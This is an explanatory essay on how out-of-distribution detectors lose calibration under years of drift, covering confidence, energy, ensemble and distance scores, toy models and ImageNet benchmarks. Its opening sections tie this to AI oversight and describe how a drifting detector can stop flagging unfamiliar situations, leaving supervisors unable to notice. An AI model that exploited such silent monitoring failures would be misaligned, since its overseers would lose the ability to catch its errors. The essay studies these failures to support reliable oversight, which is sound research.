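# Out-of-distribution detectors under decades of drift: how they lose calibration and whether the failures compound

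## How novelty detectors work and what it means for one to stay calibrated

An out-of-distribution detector is the part of a machine-learning system that flags inputs unlike its training data. Researchers also use the terms novelty detection, anomaly detection and open-set recognition for slightly different versions of the task. Without a detector, a classifier of food photographs will label a selfie as some dish, because a trained model returns an answer for any input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives this example and the more serious one of a self-driving car that should hand control back to its driver when it encounters a scene absent from its training data.

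AI safety research has a more ambitious version of the hand-over. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study how an agent can learn when some errors, such as a car crash, cannot be undone and it therefore cannot rely on trial and error. Their agent asks a mentor for help in situations far from anything it has experienced. They prove that it can eventually perform nearly as well as the mentor while the rate of requests falls towards zero. A later design, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), also uses mentors, on the ground that an agent in a fully general environment cannot guarantee safety without outside guidance. The frequency of their interventions also falls towards zero.

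Neither scheme has an end date. An agent that worked under one for thirty years would depend on its detector most in the late years, when its supervisors hear from it least. Plaut and colleagues accept that the agent must identify unfamiliar situations accurately, but their proof assumes that a measure of distance between situations is already available. A real system has to get that measure from data, which become outdated. Nobody has measured a detector over thirty years, so any claim about the thirtieth year is extrapolated from benchmark tests and a handful of long records.

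### Inputs, scores and errors

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or novel, if it comes from a different one.

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels are still among the known ones. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes this as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given the input, stays the same. For example, a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs might be shown cartoon cats. In semantic shift, some inputs belong to no known class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives an image of an aeroplane.

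The formal definitions of semantic shift are not quite consistent. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed. Taken literally, this means that a detector that looks only at inputs could not detect the shift, because the distribution of inputs would not change. In Yang and colleagues' definition, new classes come with new inputs, which fits practice better, including Wang and colleagues' own tests on images from unseen categories.

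Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift should raise an alarm at all. Yang and colleagues think it shouldn't for most image classifiers, since a good classifier should cope with a change of style. For medical images, they allow that a designer may want the model to reject any input that departs from its training distribution.

Drift is change in the input distribution that accumulates over time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on AI medical devices, lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health-care infrastructure among the sources of drift. After enough drift, every input is out-of-distribution in the strict sense, even the most ordinary case. A detector that flagged them all would be correct by that definition but useless. Under drift, "normal" therefore has to be defined more loosely, as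 an input of a known kind that the system should still handle, even if it no longer looks like inputs of that kind did in training.

A detector reduces each input x to one number, the novelty score s(x). Papers differ on whether a higher score means more or less novel; in the formulas that follow, it always means more novel. The detector raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs it flags, and the miss rate is the share of novel inputs it fails to flag.

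To set the threshold, a designer typically scores a batch of normal inputs that the model did not train on and picks the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. That 5% is the nominal rate, the false-alarm rate the designer has chosen. The procedure needs no novel inputs, but the designer has to accept whatever miss rate results. The literature's terms can be confusing here, because Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as the "positive" class, so their "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the miss rate of a detector with 5% false alarms.

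The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common summary of detector performance that doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random normal one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that normal inputs tend to score higher than novel ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used it to avoid having to pick a threshold. They also warn that it is not ideal when one class is far more common than the other, which matters here because novel inputs are usually rare.

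### Four kinds of score

The simplest score uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier produces one raw number per class, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to one. The score is what the top class leaves over:

s(x) = 1 − max_c p(c | x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline, but they also showed that it means little by itself. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. Softmax uses exponentials, which turn modest differences among the network's raw outputs into large differences among the probabilities. Real digits scored even higher than noise, and the AUROC for distinguishing the two was 0.90. The method did much worse when the new inputs were more like the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and then given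 weblogs, the AUROC was 0.61.

Ensemble methods replace one network with several. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five by default, all trained on the same data but from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. With M members, where p_m is the prediction of member m and p̄ the average prediction, a standard measure of their disagreement is

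s(x) = (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_c p_m(c) log[p_m(c)/p̄(c)], which is zero when a member's prediction p_m matches the average p̄ and grows as they differ more. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses it to measure ensemble diversity. The reasoning is that members should agree near the training data, which they all had to fit, and disagree far from it, where nothing constrains them to agree. But that disagreement isn't guaranteed. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Members that have converged on similar solutions can agree about a strange input and all be wrong.

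Distance methods do make the comparison, though inside the network. Let f(x) be the features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its output layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, work out the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how widely the features spread in each direction. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

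s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by its usual spread, so a small departure counts heavily in directions where the training features hardly vary. One test used CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) as the normal data and the LSUN collection of scenes as the novel data. At 5% false alarms, the miss rate was 9%, compared with 54% for ODIN, a refined confidence score.

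Density methods skip the classifier and model the inputs themselves. A generative model with parameters θ learns a probability density p(x; θ) from the training inputs, and the score is the negative log-likelihood:

s(x) = −log p(x; θ)

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, describe the intuition that a classifier should decline to answer where the density is low, because it has probably seen too few examples there to decide reliably. They cite Bishop (1994) for the idea. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop's paper, tested a novelty measure on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Bishop was concerned that industry hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could easily show that one would keep giving reliable outputs once it was in routine use.

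All four scores measure a proxy for novelty, a point Li and colleagues argue most strongly. A confidence score measures doubt about which known label to assign, and a distance score measures how unusual the features are. Neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution. If the aeroplane happens to have the features the network uses to tell cats from dogs, it gets a confident label. Li and colleagues conclude that detecting novelty with a classifier trained only on normal data is misconceived. That seems too strong as practical advice, since some of these scores separate some kinds of novelty well. But their argument matters for drift, because a proxy is useful as long as it correlates with novelty, and a test on today's data cannot show that the correlation will hold in twenty years.

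### Noise or silence

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, like forecasters, call a prediction calibrated when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A detector is calibrated when its actual false-alarm rate matches the nominal rate and its scores still rank novel inputs above normal ones. Either condition can fail without the other. If only the false-alarm rate is off, changing the threshold fixes it, but no threshold helps once the ranking is lost. If novel and normal inputs have the same distribution of scores, for example, a threshold that catches 95% of the novel ones also flags 95% of the normal ones.

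A toy calculation shows how steady drift could cause each failure. Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 then gives 5% false alarms. Suppose also that the scores of one kind of novel input have the same spread but a mean of 3. The detector misses 9% of those inputs.

Now let the mean of the normal scores move by 0.1 standard deviations a year while the detector and its threshold stay put, and let the novelty keep its distance of 3 above the normal inputs of the day. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the drift runs towards the threshold, then after t years

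false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(1.645 − 0.1t)

miss rate = Φ(1.645 − 3 − 0.1t)

If it runs away from the threshold, the sign of 0.1t changes in both lines.

| Years | Towards threshold: false alarms | Towards threshold: misses | Away from threshold: false alarms | Away from threshold: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 74% |
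| 30 | 91% | under 0.01% | under 0.001% | 95% |

As the scores of ordinary inputs drift towards the threshold, the detector raises more false alarms. It eventually misses almost no novel inputs, but this helps little because the true alarms are hard to pick out from the false ones. If one input in a thousand is novel, about one alarm in 56 is genuine at the start and about one in 900 after thirty years. Operators would presumably switch the detector off well before then.

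Drift away from the threshold is arguably worse than drift toward it, because the detector raises fewer alarms and so appears to improve. Over the first ten years, false alarms fall from 5% to under half a percent, and the people who answer them have less to do, but the miss rate quadruples. Operators can estimate the false alarm rate by checking what the detector flagged. To learn about misses, they must check what it let pass, and they see no reason to do that when there are few alarms.

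The AUROC stays at 0.98 for the full thirty years in both directions, because the gap between novel and normal scores never changes. A team that tracked only AUROC would see no problem with the detector.

The ranking itself fails if the novel inputs instead stay at a score of 3 and only the normal inputs drift upwards. The AUROC then falls to 0.92 after ten years, 0.76 after twenty and 0.50 after thirty, when the two sets of scores coincide. After that it drops below 0.5, and ordinary inputs look stranger than novel ones. The same reversal appears in ten years of real traffic on a university network.

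None of this is a forecast, because the rate of 0.1 a year is a round number and real drift comes in jumps, changes direction and alters the spread of the scores as well as their mean. Similarly, the FDA says that retrospective tests and static benchmarks for medical devices can give a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing settings.

### Accumulation, compounding and upkeep

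False alarms in the noisy case rise by 21 percentage points in the first decade, 38 in the second and 27 in the third. The early acceleration comes entirely from the shape of the bell curve, whose thin tail crosses the threshold before its thick middle. The failures don't compound, because the distance from the training data grows by the same amount every year and no error causes another.

Compounding means that earlier errors cause later ones. The difference is easier to see in the displacement of the threshold than in the error rates. Let e be the distance, in standard deviations, between where the threshold is and where it ought to be, and suppose that each year

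next year's e = (1 + k) × this year's e + 0.1

With k = 0 this is the toy example, and e reaches 3 after thirty years. With k = 0.1, each year's error adds a further tenth of itself, and e is 1.6 after ten years, 5.7 after twenty and 16.4 after thirty. With k = −0.1, a tenth of the error is removed each year, and e levels off just below 1. An e of 1 in the noisy direction still means 26% false alarms against a nominal 5%, so a detector isn't necessarily safe because its error has levelled off.

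The value of k depends largely on what happens to the detector after deployment. If the detector is frozen, k is zero for its internal workings because they never change, but its errors could still compound through the agent's actions. An agent that misses one unfamiliar situation and acts anyway may end up in stranger ones.

A self-updating detector adjusts itself using its own unlabelled decisions. It can follow drift without human labour, but k can turn positive because accepting a novel input as normal makes the detector less likely to flag the next similar one.

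People supply a maintained detector with fresh labels. In the toy example, if staff relabelled a sample of inputs each year and adjusted the threshold to match, the false alarm rate would never exceed about 6%. If they did this every five years, the rate would climb to about 13% before each correction. Adjusting the threshold would not fix a reversed ranking. That would require a new score, and therefore labelled examples of novelty as well, or at least a detector retrained on current data.

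Medical regulation has a rough counterpart to these regimes. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes through a defined learning process, which may be fully automated. The devices the agency had allowed onto the market by then were typically locked. The match is loose because a locked algorithm becomes a maintained one if its makers update it by hand, and an adaptive algorithm may learn from labelled or unlabelled cases. The FDA has since issued final guidance on changes that makers plan in advance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

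The agent that Plaut and colleagues describe is also a maintained system, since each answer from the mentor works as a fresh label. The agent is meant to need fewer answers over time, but in a world that keeps drifting, unfamiliar situations keep arriving, and a working detector should keep triggering requests for help. A supervisor who sees fewer requests can't tell from the count alone whether the agent has learned its surroundings or its detector has drifted and stopped flagging unfamiliar situations.

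## Classifier confidence and ensembles, tested on ImageNet

The cheapest novelty detector is a classifier that somebody has already trained. It needs no second model and no examples of novelty, because the score comes from numbers the classifier produces anyway. These raw outputs, one per class, are the logits. Write z_c(x) for the logit of class c on input x. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities,

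p(c | x) = exp(z_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

and the maximum-softmax score is 1 minus the largest of them. The energy score, a later and popular alternative, leaves out the division:

s(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c(x))

The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy score is roughly the largest logit with its sign reversed. An input looks novel when no class gets a high logit.

With three classes, for example, logits of 10, 5 and 5 give the same top softmax probability as logits of 2, −3 and −3, 98.7%, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Their energy scores are −10.0 and −2.0, so only energy marks the second input as much more novel. Using energy helps if unfamiliar inputs tend to produce low logits for every class.

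### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a classifier's confidence rises as an input moves away from everything in its training data if it is a ReLU network, a very common kind. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the proof relies on how simple this makes the network.

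If we fix which units are on and which are off, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. The whole network then reduces to a linear formula, z(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row v_c for each class. A finite network has finitely many on/off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.

For an input x, the point αx moves outward in a straight line as the number α grows. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

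In that last region the logit of class c is α(v_c·x) + a_c. Let k be the class with the largest v_c·x. Its lead over any other class l is

z_k − z_l = α(v_k·x − v_l·x) + (a_k − a_l)

and this grows in proportion to α. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. As α increases, the probability of class k approaches 1 and the novelty score approaches zero. The proof needs only that no two rows of V are identical in that region, which holds for practically any trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, as some refinements of softmax do, only postpones the result. The energy score fails in the same way whenever v_k·x is positive, because the largest logit then grows without limit.

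Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, which limits how far an image can be scaled. Their experiments suggest that a network can become overconfident without much scaling. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid brightness range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them.

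They also tried to reduce overconfidence by training the network to spread its probability evenly across classes when shown noise images that had been altered to provoke confidence. With the false alarm rate held at 5%, the share of house-number images that the CIFAR-10 network missed fell from 78% to 12%. For CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in other classes, the miss rate stayed at 71%. The training had taught the network to doubt noise and some kinds of image that were easy to tell apart from its training data, but it didn't help the network detect new images that resembled that data.

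The theorem matters most for drift in unbounded inputs such as sums of money, message counts or file sizes. A count that grows by 10% a year is about 17 times larger after thirty years. If most of a network's inputs grew together like this and nobody rescaled them, a confidence detector would eventually raise fewer alarms as the inputs moved further from its training data. This is an extrapolation from geometry, and real quantities grow at different rates. Confidence can also dip along the way when the leading class changes.

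### A change of style against a new class

For photographs, the evidence has to come from tests, and most tests mix the two kinds of shift. The novel images usually come from another collection, so they show new classes but also differ in framing, resolution and subject matter. Any of these differences could produce a high AUROC. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023; a different Yang from the survey's) introduced a test set designed to separate the two kinds of shift.

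Their normal data is ImageNet-1K, a thousand classes of photographs that are the standard test for image classifiers. The novel images come from ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset that includes ImageNet-1K and whose images were all gathered by the same procedure. The team removed every class that is a parent or child of a known class. "Frozen dessert", for example, is not one of the thousand classes but includes ice cream, which is. They also removed all living things, since categories like "herbivore" cut across the hierarchy of names, and classes that people can't reliably tell from a known one, as with violas and violins. After 20 hours of choosing classes by hand and six hours of checking images, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

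In a test of nine detectors on 13 networks, the best of the newer detectors had an AUROC of 0.901 on an older test set, OpenImage-O, against 0.846 for maximum softmax. On ImageNet-OOD, where the new classes come in the same style as the old ones, the best newer detector had 0.807 against 0.798. Most of several years' apparent progress in detecting new classes disappeared on this test set.

A second test kept the new classes as the novel inputs but replaced the normal photographs with altered pictures of the thousand known classes, including digitally corrupted photographs, sketches, and renditions such as paintings and cartoons. A detector of new classes should still score the new classes higher than these altered pictures.

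| Score | AUROC, ordinary photographs | AUROC, corrupted photographs | AUROC, renditions | AUROC, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Largest logit | 0.805 | 0.523 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| ViM (logits and features) | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |

Every score is below 0.5 on sketches, so a sketch of a familiar object tends to look more novel than an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar one. Maximum softmax is close to guessing, and the newer scores are worse.

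Energy and two other newer scores still reacted more to renditions than to new classes when the images were equally far from the training data. Yang and colleagues measured distance as how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet-1K photograph, using a separate network trained on other pictures without labels. In one example, the detectors initially rated a photograph of an ostrich more normal than 99% of the new-class images. After the team zoomed in on it, the classifier still identified an ostrich with 98% confidence, and its softmax score rated the photograph more normal than 95% of the new-class images. That share fell to 84% with energy and 62% with ViM.

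They also tried networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so detectors built on them should have an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. They did for new classes, but they consistently rated blurred images as novel and noisy ones as normal. Part of the reaction to style therefore comes from how the network is built, and familiarity with the subject would not remove it.

Suppose the style of ordinary pictures changes steadily while the detector stays frozen. More and more familiar objects cross the threshold and raise false alarms. Unfamiliar objects in the old style still pass undetected as often as before. Li and colleagues found that maximum softmax on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the operators then raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, even more unfamiliar objects pass. This matches the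 toy example in which normal scores rise and novel scores stay put, and the renditions and sketches are already beyond the point where the two sets of scores coincide. The experiment doesn't show how many years of real change a sketch corresponds to. It also shows no sign of compounding, since the detector scores each image separately and a wrong score for one has no effect on the next.

Some of these alarms are arguably not false. A classifier gets many sketches wrong, and an operator may want to know when the system is about to label an ostrich as something else. Yang and colleagues therefore also scored the detectors on failures, treating an image as normal only if the classifier had labelled it correctly. By this standard, the AUROC of maximum softmax, the oldest and simplest score, rises from 0.48 to 0.76 on renditions, and maximum softmax beats every newer score in every comparison.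 The largest-logit score does slightly better than softmax on new classes in ordinary photographs, but only by rating misclassified familiar images as more normal, which is the wrong way to improve a safety alarm.

Newer detectors often use CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that can compare a picture with any list of class names. Some score a picture only by its similarity to the known class names, while others add names or phrases meant to cover everything else. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine of these detectors on the OOD-X benchmarks. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95 on the tests that most papers use, but between 0.67 and 0.81 on ImageNet-X, which splits the thousand ImageNet classes into known and novel so that closely related classes are separated (Dalmatians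 are known and Great Pyrenees are novel).

The next benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, adds corrupted and restyled pictures to both the normal and the novel images. Every detector lost about 4 to 7 points, and the ranking of normal and novel images weakened but did not reverse. This benchmark is probably closer to real drift than the test with sketches, because new kinds of object usually appear in pictures taken with the cameras in use at the time. The reversals in ImageNet-OOD look more like the worst case, in which only the familiar objects change appearance.

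OOD-X also includes satellite images in which the change of style is the year of capture. On these, all nine detectors had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.56. CLIP's difficulty in telling building and land-use types apart in any year is a more likely cause than the passage of time. Without further training, CLIP identified only 20% of the known types in images from the training years and 23% in images from other years.

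Noda and colleagues found that no detector was best in every test. NegPrompt ranked first on ImageNet-X but last on wildlife camera images. A team that picks the leading detector today has little reason to expect it to remain the best as its inputs change.

### Doubt between labels

Li and colleagues argue that better scores have helped so little because confidence measures doubt between the known labels, and ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn whether any of them fits. They expected this to cause two kinds of error and found both.

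Some normal inputs are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, such as a desk with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The network rightly splits its probability among those classes, so the score is high. When the researchers used only such photographs as the normal data, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was around 0.6.

The opposite error is to miss a novel input because it happens to fit one label well. When a small network trained to tell cars from trucks was shown dogs, its confidence that they were trucks was distributed almost exactly like its confidence on real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. Larger models make the same error. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet was as confident on pictures of striped textures as on ordinary photographs. Across 14 models and three sets of novel images, maximum softmax missed 66.5% of the novel images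 on average at a 5% false-alarm rate.

They report even worse figures for language. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, failed to flag about 95% of sentence pairs from a collection of image captions. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the captions pose the same task with the same three possible answers. That makes it covariate shift, and a model that can still answer doesn't need to flag the inputs. Li and colleagues themselves argue that models should usually cope with such changes rather than flag them.

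They also test outlier exposure, one of the usual remedies, which adds a second set of images to the training data and rewards the network for being unsure about them. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most kinds of new class, though not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the added images. It also cut the network's accuracy on restyled pictures of known classes by more than ten per cent. Under drift, that loss outweighs the gain, because the network becomes worse at handling ordinary inputs just as their appearance starts to change.

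Adding an explicit "something else" class has a similar limit. In one test, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the training examples of "something else" were cups and skyscrapers. The network learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. A designer can only collect examples that exist at the time, so this remedy would presumably work less well over the years as new inputs became less like those examples.

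Using a larger model helps more. Across 54 image models, the AUROC of maximum softmax rose roughly in line with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Beyond that point, the training data mattered more. The best results on ImageNet-OOD came from models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of the benchmark's novel images, so those models had already seen the "novel" classes. A model trained today can't have seen objects that first appear in 2050, so some of the advantage of large models on current benchmarks won't carry over to a detector that has to work for decades.

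Even the largest model in the study, an image model called ViT-G/14 DINOv2, missed 56% of ImageNet-OOD with maximum softmax. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier with access to both normal and novel images, to see how well anyone could do with that model's internal features, and it still left an error of more than 5%. The gap between 5% and what real detectors achieve shows that much of the information is there and that the scores fail to use it. (They report related failures for distance scores and for generative models.)

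Their account of the mechanism is convincing, but confidence is still somewhat useful. An AUROC of 0.8 on a test designed to be hard is well above guessing, and softmax does better still at catching mistakes. The argument does undermine the hope that a better formula for the same logits will fix the problem, because if dogs and trucks produce the same logits, every formula gives them the same score.

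### What an ensemble adds

An ensemble provides another measure of uncertainty, since its members can give different predictions for inputs unlike their training data. One network might classify a dog as a truck, while another classifies it as a car.

A breakdown that Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use makes the difference from ordinary doubt exact. Measure the uncertainty of a prediction p by U = 1 − Σ_c p_c², which is zero when one class has all the probability. Then

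uncertainty of the averaged prediction = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members

where disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes. Take two members and two classes. If both members give 50% to each class, the total is 0.5 and all of it is ordinary doubt. If one is certain of the first class and the other is certain of the second, the average is again 50% each and the total is again 0.5, but now all of it is disagreement. A single network could never reveal the second case, because each member on its own is certain.

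The standard test of whether this helps under shift is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images at five levels of intensity. They then measured the gap between confidence and accuracy by grouping predictions by confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were right, and averaging the differences. This gap measures calibration in the forecaster's sense. A detector based on confidence depends on calibration, because it can only give useful warnings of mistakes if confidence falls when accuracy does.

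For every method, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew as the corruption became stronger. Ensembles of ten networks had the smallest gap. Across the corrupted versions of ImageNet, the median gap was 10.2 percentage points for a single network and 3.2 for the ensemble. In the worst quarter of the corruptions, it was at least 16.4 points for the single network and 5.3 for the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's median gap was 3.7 points, but in its worst quarter the gap was 11 points or more. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of ten.

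Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on held-out normal data so that confidence matches accuracy, fell between the two. It worked well on unshifted images but worse as the shift increased, with a median gap of 7.2 points on ImageNet. A detector's threshold has the same weakness because it is also a constant that the designer fits once to normal data.

One of their experiments resembles drift more closely than blurring photographs does. They trained networks on 37 million online advertisements to predict clicks, then replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones to roughly imitate how codes appear and disappear over time. Ensembles still predicted clicks best at most levels of randomization. But their median gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.0 points, against 9.7 for a single network, so they lost their advantage on this measure. Temperature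 scaling gave worse results than leaving the network's confidence unadjusted. The ranking of methods on corrupted images may not hold for other kinds of data.

### Members that agree and are wrong

Ensembles do better, at least on images, but disagreement among their members does not seem to be the reason. Abe and colleagues tested this on ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, using shifted images that kept their original classes. Members disagreed more on the shifted images, but each member was also less certain on average. Among images with the same average uncertainty per member, disagreement was almost the same on shifted and normal data, so measuring it added almost nothing to what the members' individual uncertainty already showed.

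On normal images, ensemble members that are individually confident mostly agree with one another. If disagreement depends on individual confidence in the same way under shift, confident members will mostly agree on shifted images too. They are also wrong more often on those images, so they will more often agree on a wrong answer. Abe and colleagues did not count such cases directly or test new classes, but their result suggests that disagreement will rarely expose an error that every member makes confidently.

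If one network in an ensemble tells cats from dogs by features that an aeroplane also has, the others probably use the same features, because the networks have so much in common. Abe and colleagues found that even ensembles of networks with different architectures but similar accuracy were no more robust than a single network that matched the ensemble's accuracy on normal data.

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reaches a similar conclusion for ImageNet-scale image networks, where disagreement between ensemble members is a poor sign of novelty. Ensembles detect novelty better than single networks because each member, used as a detector, makes different errors, and averaging cancels some of them. Calculating an energy score for each member and averaging the scores works better than measuring how far the members diverge.

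Abe and colleagues also found that one larger network could match an ensemble of smaller ones. The larger network improved on largely the same images as the ensemble, with a correlation of 0.81 on normal data and 0.76 on shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the width of their single networks but saw no gain in calibration under strong corruption. The two results may be compatible, because Abe and colleagues compared networks that already performed equally well on normal data, and doubling the width may not have been enough to match ten networks.

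Larger models also create a problem for detectors that rely on disagreement. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, first considers an ensemble in which each member is the average of M networks. As M grows, the averages approach the same value, so the disagreement between them shrinks towards zero whether or not the input is familiar. Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. The AUROC for detecting house numbers by disagreement fell slowly as the groups got larger.

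Kirsch suspects that a wide network behaves like such an average internally. In ensembles of ten simple networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, although accuracy barely changed. Kirsch then cut a single wide network into ten overlapping parts and recovered much of the lost disagreement. Kirsch says this is consistent with the idea but doesn't prove it.

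Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks with more training data. With unlimited normal data, they argue, a model's parameters become certain and ensemble members agree on every input, including novel ones. In a test with three classes, an approximation that places a range of plausible values on the final layer's weights became worse at detecting novelty as the data grew, until it was hardly better than a single network. The argument is strongest for simple models like that final layer. Large networks in an ensemble could in principle fit any amount of normal data perfectly and still differ on other inputs, but the experiments above suggest that in practice they don't differ enough.

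### How far agreement can be trusted

The case for ensembles doesn't depend on all of this going away. Confidence and ensemble scores are cheap, they do well on many benchmarks, and disagreement has a real link to error that needs no labels. The Brier score of a prediction is its squared distance from the right answer, with 0 for certainty in the right class and 2 for certainty in a wrong one. Abe and colleagues use the fact that

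average Brier score of the members = Brier score of the averaged prediction + disagreement

Since no Brier score can be negative, the members' average error is at least as large as their disagreement. In the earlier example, one member is certain of the first class and the other of the second. Their disagreement is 0.5, so their average error must be at least 0.5, whatever the true class is. An operator can calculate this lower bound for new inputs without labels.

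High disagreement among an ensemble's members proves that something is wrong, but zero disagreement is compatible with any amount of error, because every member can assign full confidence to the same wrong class. An ensemble left in place for decades would reliably detect drift that makes its members disagree, but not drift that leads them all to the same wrong answer.

Across the many networks that Abe and colleagues compared, accuracy on shifted images correlated strongly with accuracy on normal images (above 0.84), and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for detection. Together, these results suggest that a better classifier usually makes a better detector, so improving classifiers may help novelty detection more than most new detection scores have.

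The clearest exception comes from wildlife pictures in OOD-X, which were gathered outside the laboratory. Giving CLIP a few labelled examples of each known species raised its accuracy on these pictures from 8% to 41% with one method and to 45% with another. But the AUROC for detecting unknown species fell from 0.76 to 0.71 with the first method and from 0.72 to 0.66 with the second. A system whose owners judge each update by accuracy alone could therefore get worse at detecting new species without their noticing.

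In Kirsch's digit experiment, disagreement shrank as the networks grew, yet the AUROC for telling digits from clothing rose slightly. The scale of the scores had changed, but they still ranked the inputs as well as before. Replacing an ensemble with one made of larger networks while keeping the old threshold would therefore produce fewer alarms and more misses, even without drift.

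## Distance in feature space, and features that collapse

A ResNet-18, a small image classifier, reduces each CIFAR-10 picture to 512 features, which its last layer turns into ten logits. That step can lose information, so two inputs with the same logits may have different features. Distance detectors work on the features and can flag an input whose features lie far from those of the training data, even if the classifier labels it with full confidence.

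### From features to a distance

The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues scores an input by the squared distance from its features to the nearest class average, with each direction rescaled by its usual spread.

Suppose the feature space has two directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. An input 3 units from the nearest average along the first direction scores 3² = 9. An input only half a unit away along the second scores (0.5/0.1)² = 25, so the detector rates it much more novel.

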